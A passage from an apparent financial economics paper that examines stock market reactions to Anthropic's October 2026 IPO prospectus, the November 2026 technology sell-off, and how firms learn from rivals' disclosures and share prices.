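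Anthropic's prospectus is a better test because it appeared on a known day, October 26, 2026. The closing figures come from 金融界's *Anthropic招股书重燃AI交易热情* (2026), except SpaceX's, which comes from now財經's *美股走勢丨納指收市升0.82% 輝達率晶片股造好*. *앤트로픽 상장 신청에 뉴욕증시 상승⋯나스닥 0.83%↑* (정, 2026) gives the same figures for the main chip companies.

| October 26, 2026 | Change | Change minus that of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
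| S&P 500 | +0.70% | |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | +2.82% | +2.12 points |
| AMD | +2.80% | +2.10 points |
| Nvidia | +2.39% | +1.69 points |
| Broadcom | +2.33% | +1.63 points |
| Microsoft | +1.54% | +0.84 points |
| SpaceX | −0.4% | −1.1 points |

Chip companies clearly beat the market, but chip shares usually swing more than the market. If $\beta$ is 1.8 for the chip index, a 0.70% rise in the market predicts a 1.26% rise in the index, and the abnormal return shrinks to about 1.6%. The prospectus showed $161.2 billion of lease commitments to Broadcom, which made it the supplier with the most to gain, yet its shares rose less than the chip index. Investors seem to have responded more to relief about AI spending in general than to which supplier held which contract. 정 links the relief to Anthropic's large cash holdings, which is consistent with investors having worried about whether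 labs could pay their bills.

Other news that day makes even this estimate uncertain. Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion to pay for AI, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agreed to buy up to $5 billion of the shares. Oil prices fell on hopes of a settlement with Iran. The chip index had also dropped about 25% from its peak, so some investors may have been looking for a reason to buy. SpaceX, which earns $15 billion a year from Anthropic and competes with it through xAI, announced its own chip-leasing deal of about $40 billion.

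Broadcom rose another 4% the next day, when the S&P 500 rose 0.6%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains driven by tech rally* (2026) reports that the investment bank D.A. Davidson had upgraded the stock, citing Anthropic's IPO. Over the two days, Broadcom gained 6.4% and the S&P 500 gained 1.3%. Part of the difference may be due to a $63 billion financing deal for Anthropic's equipment, which Broadcom had disclosed on the Monday.

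Two weeks earlier, on October 12, a conference warning from Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had moved chip shares about as much as the prospectus did. Tan said a shortage of capital could hold back AI construction more than a shortage of chips or electricity. The chip index fell 2.6% that day while the S&P 500 barely changed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026). The chip index had already been falling, and this was its fourth fall in a row, so Tan's warning may not explain all of it.

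### The technology sell-off of November 2026

On November 5, the Nasdaq fell by close to 6% and the S&P 500 by 4%. The timing suggests this was not a delayed reaction to Anthropic's prospectus, which had disclosed the company's losses and computing commitments ten days earlier. Chip shares rose on the day the prospectus came out, and large investors don't need eight trading days to notice a loss of $80.7 billion. Damodaran describes the US elections of November 3 as the catalyst.

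Interest rates are another likely cause. On November 19, when Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price, the S&P 500 fell for the fifth day in a row. Market prices implied a 94% chance of a December rate rise, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). The Dow Jones lost 1,100 points that day, and technology was not the main drag, according to Dittman's *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%* (2026).

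Higher rates hurt companies with distant profits most. In PitchBook's formula for Anthropic, raising investors' required return from 12% to 12.5% lowers the value by 7%, even when the revenue and margin forecasts stay the same. That is about the size of the Nasdaq's fall on November 5. Disclosure may have contributed to the November falls, but price movements alone are not enough to tell how much.

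### What companies learn from one another

One company's filing can include information that another company has not yet published. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus gave the price and length of its computing contract with Anthropic, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. A rival lab's accounts can also be informative, even if the two labs have no contract with each other, because labs buy similar chips and sell to similar customers.

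How much an outsider learns depends on how closely the two companies resemble each other. Suppose an outsider's error about OpenAI's finances has a standard deviation $\sigma$, and its correlation with the error about Anthropic's is $\rho$. If Anthropic then publishes everything, the standard deviation for OpenAI falls to

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by only 13%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40%. In the earlier example, where errors about finances and growth were 0.3 and 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the total error for OpenAI from 0.67 to 0.65. The gain could be larger if outsiders could also learn about the growth of the whole industry from Anthropic's accounts.

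In a 2013 paper, the accounting researchers Brad Badertscher, Nemit Shroff and Hal White studied this effect among private companies. They argued that listed companies' filings, and the analysts and journalists who discuss them, reduce uncertainty for everyone in an industry. They found that private companies' investment responded more strongly to their growth opportunities in industries with a larger presence of listed companies. These industries may differ in other ways, which makes the cause harder to establish, but the finding suggests that Anthropic's listing could improve decisions at labs that remain private.

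Managers also learn from share prices. In 2014, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard found that when the valuation of a company's listed peers rose by one standard deviation, the company invested 5.9% more. A company and its peers often benefit from the same boom, so this alone doesn't show that managers learn from peers' share prices. But the link was stronger where a company's own share price contained less information, and it weakened after a company went public. Both patterns are what we would expect if managers use peers' prices to get information that their own company's share price doesn't provide.

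OpenAI has no public share price, so by this reasoning Anthropic's should matter a great deal to it. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expected a successful Anthropic IPO to make it easier for OpenAI to list in 2027. But Anthropic's value swung by 64% in less than two weeks after it listed, and a rival that planned its data centres around that price would build the price's errors into its plans along with the information it contains.
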